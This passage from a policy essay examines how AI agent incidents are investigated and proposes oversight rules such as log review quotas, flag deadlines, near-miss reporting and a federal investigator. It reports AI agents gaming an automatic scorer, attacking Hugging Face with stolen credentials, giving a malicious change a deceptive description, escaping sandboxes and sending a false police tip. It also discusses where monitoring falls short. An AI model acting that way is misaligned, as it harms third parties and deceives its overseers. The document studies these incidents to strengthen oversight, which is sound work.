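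A rule meant to catch incidents like these would therefore have to apply to a developer's own tests and include events that injured nobody.

### What an investigator needs

Reporting a root cause requires a method for finding it. Ezell and colleagues adapt one from investigations of human error in fields such as aviation, and divide causes into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a webpage with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent did with its inputs. The term "cognitive" only classifies behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

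The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, during an exercise on live webpages, is a good case to try this on. The framework divides cognitive errors into four types, and each could explain the tip:

| Possible error | What the transcript might show | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: the model missed the signs that the form went to the police | The page names the police, but the model's reasoning never mentions them | Changing how the browser tool presents pages |
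| Understanding: it took the form for a harmless example | The reasoning describes the submission as practice | Telling the model that the sites are real |
| Decision-making: it recognised a real tip line and submitted anyway | The reasoning mentions detectives or a real case, then continues | Further training |
| Action execution: it planned to fill in the form without sending it | The plan stops before submission, but the tool call submits | Making the tool ask for confirmation |

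The context also contributed to the incident, since no user wanted the tip sent and the model had a tool that could submit forms on live websites. Blocking submissions during this exercise would have prevented the incident whichever error the model made. But an agent that books appointments has to submit forms, so the developer would still need to know which error it was.

The transcript alone may not be enough to tell. An investigator would also want the exact version of the model, its settings, a record of recent changes to it, and documentation of what the browser tool could do. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep all this along with complete logs, and keep the logs longer when incidents are more likely or could do more harm, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. They also want investigators to be able to rerun the incident on the same version of the model. If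 Haiku submitted the form in 40 of 50 reruns, the cause would probably be a tendency of the model, but if it did so only once, the original tip might have been a fluke.

The categories sometimes overlap. A reward used in training is part of the system, but it also defines the agent's task, so two investigators could put the same cause in different categories. Ezell and colleagues suggest choosing whichever category points to a useful fix. That works for a single incident but would make national statistics on causes unreliable.

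### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, METR set out what it wanted from outside investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and narrower ones to provide basic facts sooner.

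Its investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked there with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first message boards in May. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned fixes would work.

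OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and added a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for contact with the main message board.

The investigators then checked how complete their dataset was. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded from this that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Outside experts could use the same method to check other companies that say they have handed over everything. The method requires a second record to compare with the first, and in the Tesla case the second record existed only because the police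 had kept the car's computers.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder had described them as trying to steal solutions to the test. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way. Hiding the answers better would therefore do little to stop a similar attack. Removing impossible tasks should help more, though it wouldn't correct a model that is willing to attack a third party when it gets stuck.

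The investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped to attack another company, but it ruled out the kind of reruns that later led Anthropic to revise its account of Claude's motives.

The AI agents that read most of the material for the investigators ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attacking agents. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them, though they doubt they would have noticed.

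OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it gave the investigators free use of its models. It could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them into the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

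The investigators were also under a subtler influence. They write that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, and I see no reason to doubt them. But even an honest investigator can't be fully independent if they need the company's goodwill to get into the next investigation.

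### What METR has done at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR over its own four break-ins, announced in September, is broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of it.

METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early November. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes no report on them, but it also omits the Hugging Face investigation, so the absence is weak evidence.

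The terms of METR's other work at Anthropic have varied widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing. In October it gave a METR team much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like" and says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto this team's conclusions. It can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

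Those redactions can be extensive. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

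The terms did leave METR free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could also disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Any agreement of this kind should include that right, because otherwise readers can't tell whether important material has been removed from a report.

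### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on staff who feel free to talk. Wijk and colleagues, for example, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

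The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what instructions they had. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, even from an evaluator it invited. But if other employees conclude that they could be fired for speaking candidly with METR, later investigators will learn less, whichever account is right.

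California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators. Lawmakers could extend it to evaluators that a developer has formally engaged. Until then, the developer's contract with an evaluator should specify what staff may share. Anthropic's agreement does this in part by allowing employees to give METR confidential information.

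### Rules that make somebody read

In most of the 2026 cases, nobody opened the relevant transcript until something external prompted a search. A law could require developers to review a minimum share of transcripts. The best precedent is flight data monitoring. A low minimum would do little, since a small random sample can easily miss incidents as rare as Anthropic's. It would be better to have software scan every test and training run, and have people read a small random share of the runs it passes as harmless.

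Scanning 481 million transcripts at a tenth of a cent each would cost about $481,000. Having people read one in 10,000 of them, at ten minutes each and $60 an hour, would cost about the same again, though very long transcripts could make the reading many times more expensive. The main objection is that a quota measures quantity, so a developer could meet it with a monitor that almost never flags anything. Extending the rule to customers' conversations would also raise the privacy problems discussed earlier, so the rule should start with the developer's own runs.

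Those who run AI agents should have to name a person whose duty is to read the logs and collect odd findings. Such a person might have connected OpenAI's separate sightings of the agents' message board. Drug companies that sell in the EU already need a qualified person who is permanently responsible for monitoring the safety of their medicines. A senior person with a few deputies might cost $1 million a year.

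The company could, however, appoint a log reader who is senior enough to blame but too junior to stop an evaluation run. If that person were also personally liable for any problems in the logs, they would have a reason not to read them. The law should therefore give the reader the power to stop runs, and judge them on whether they reviewed the logs rather than on whether they found anything.

**Deadlines for resolving flags** would address warnings that someone receives but never resolves. US federal agencies already have to fix a software flaw by a set date, often within weeks, once CISA lists it as one attackers are using. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts sets a much shorter limit of 30 minutes.

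The burden of a legal deadline for resolving flags depends on how many arrive. If a monitor raises 100 a day and staff can resolve 80, the backlog reaches 1,000 after 50 days, and each new flag waits nearly two weeks. To meet the deadline, the developer must then hire more people, improve the monitor or dismiss flags faster. Faster dismissal costs the least, and Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags even without a legal deadline. A better rule would require developers to keep the affected run or training environment paused until someone resolves the flag, and to have a second person recheck a sample of dismissals. Developers would then lose working time when reviews are slow, which some would consider too great a burden when the flags are false alarms.

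### Rules that expose delay

Developers could publish how long each incident went unnoticed, which would take almost no work because the dates are already in their files. Response times alone can make a developer's monitoring look better than it is. The Next Web describes how contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used them for unauthorised work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it only from an outside tip.

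Computer security has a precedent. The firm Mandiant publishes the median time intruders spend in a network before anyone detects them. That figure fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023, partly because ransomware gangs announce themselves to demand payment, so it can improve without better detection.

The strongest objection to publishing discovery lags is that it penalises developers that search their old records. Suppose two developers each have four incidents, with lags of 5, 10, 90 and 200 days. One finds all four and reports a median lag of 50 days. The other finds only the two recent incidents, with lags of 5 and 10 days, and reports a median of 7.5. Developers should therefore also publish how many transcripts they searched, how far back they went and what prompted each discovery. Even then, a regulator should treat a long lag more leniently if the developer found the incident through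 its own search than if a victim uncovered it.

**Protected reporting of near misses.** Companies decide which minor events to disclose, so one developer may never hear that another's agents have found a new way out of a sandbox. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation is the obvious model. An AI equivalent with ten analysts, at $200,000 each, would cost about $2 million a year. It should accept reports from individual employees as well as companies, since the person who notices something odd may not decide what gets published.

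Such a reporting system could easily fill up with routine events. Agents in training may test their limits thousands of times a day, and reporting each attempt separately would recreate the problem with the FDA's device database. Companies could instead send counts of familiar behaviour and full descriptions of anything new.

A more serious worry is that a developer would report a real intrusion as a near miss to keep it confidential. NASA's reporting system does not protect reports of accidents or crimes. An AI version should likewise not protect reports that an agent entered someone else's system, however the developer classifies them, because the victim needs to know.

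### Planting incidents to test the readers

Even with all of these rules, reviewers could look busy and still miss the incidents that matter. Planting fake incidents in the logs would test whether they do. Airport X-ray machines can insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage, to check whether screeners notice and to keep them alert. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security reportedly got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a weakness that statistics on confiscated items would not have revealed.

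METR has already run related tests on AI developers. According to its *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in an exercise published in March 2026. In another, published in October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Employing two people for three weeks at salaries of $200,000 a year each would cost about $23,000, which makes this one of the cheapest proposals here. The developer's staff would also need to spend time helping the testers and fixing what they found.

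Drills could also lead responders to dismiss a real alert as a planted incident. Responders can already mistake a real alert for an ordinary hacking test, as OpenAI's did on June 27. The organisers should therefore reveal that an incident was planted only after responders have finished dealing with it. An outside body should choose some of the planted incidents, so that they include kinds the developer has not thought of.

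### An investigator with the power to obtain logs

When OpenAI was investigated, it chose the dates, agreed the questions and decided what the investigators could publish. It was generous in many ways, but it could have refused. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that has "the authority to compel documents and testimony" and could work with outside experts such as METR.

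The NTSB is the best precedent for an AI investigator. It can demand records, and the companies involved don't control its conclusions. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which reduces the legal risk of cooperating, but leaves the underlying facts available to victims. The NTSB has around 400 staff and costs roughly $140 million a year, for every kind of transport. An AI investigator that took on a few serious cases a year could be much smaller. For comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 to fund all its work.

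An independent auditor checks a company's precautions in advance, whereas an investigator works out why they failed. Lawmakers sometimes propose audits after an incident. Reuters (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, six members of the US House proposed compulsory security audits by auditors the Commerce Department would accredit.

The strongest objection to compulsory investigation is that it could make companies less open. OpenAI volunteered more data when METR pointed out gaps, but a company under a government order might hand over only what the order described, after legal review. This problem is less serious if the legal power is a last resort, for use when a company refuses or its account isn't credible. The investigator would also hold transcripts full of working attack methods, which would make it an attractive target for spies. Secure access on the company's premises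 would reduce that risk. Finally, the government would have to compete with AI developers for the few people who can do this work. Borrowing experts from non-profits would ease the shortage, provided they have no financial stake in the company or its competitors.

An investigator's powers are also useless if the log no longer exists. Anthropic took six to eight months to find its fourth incident, so even the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs might have been too short. Developers should keep the transcripts of their own tests for at least two years. Few of these transcripts contain customers' private information, so the main costs are storing them and securing them against theft.
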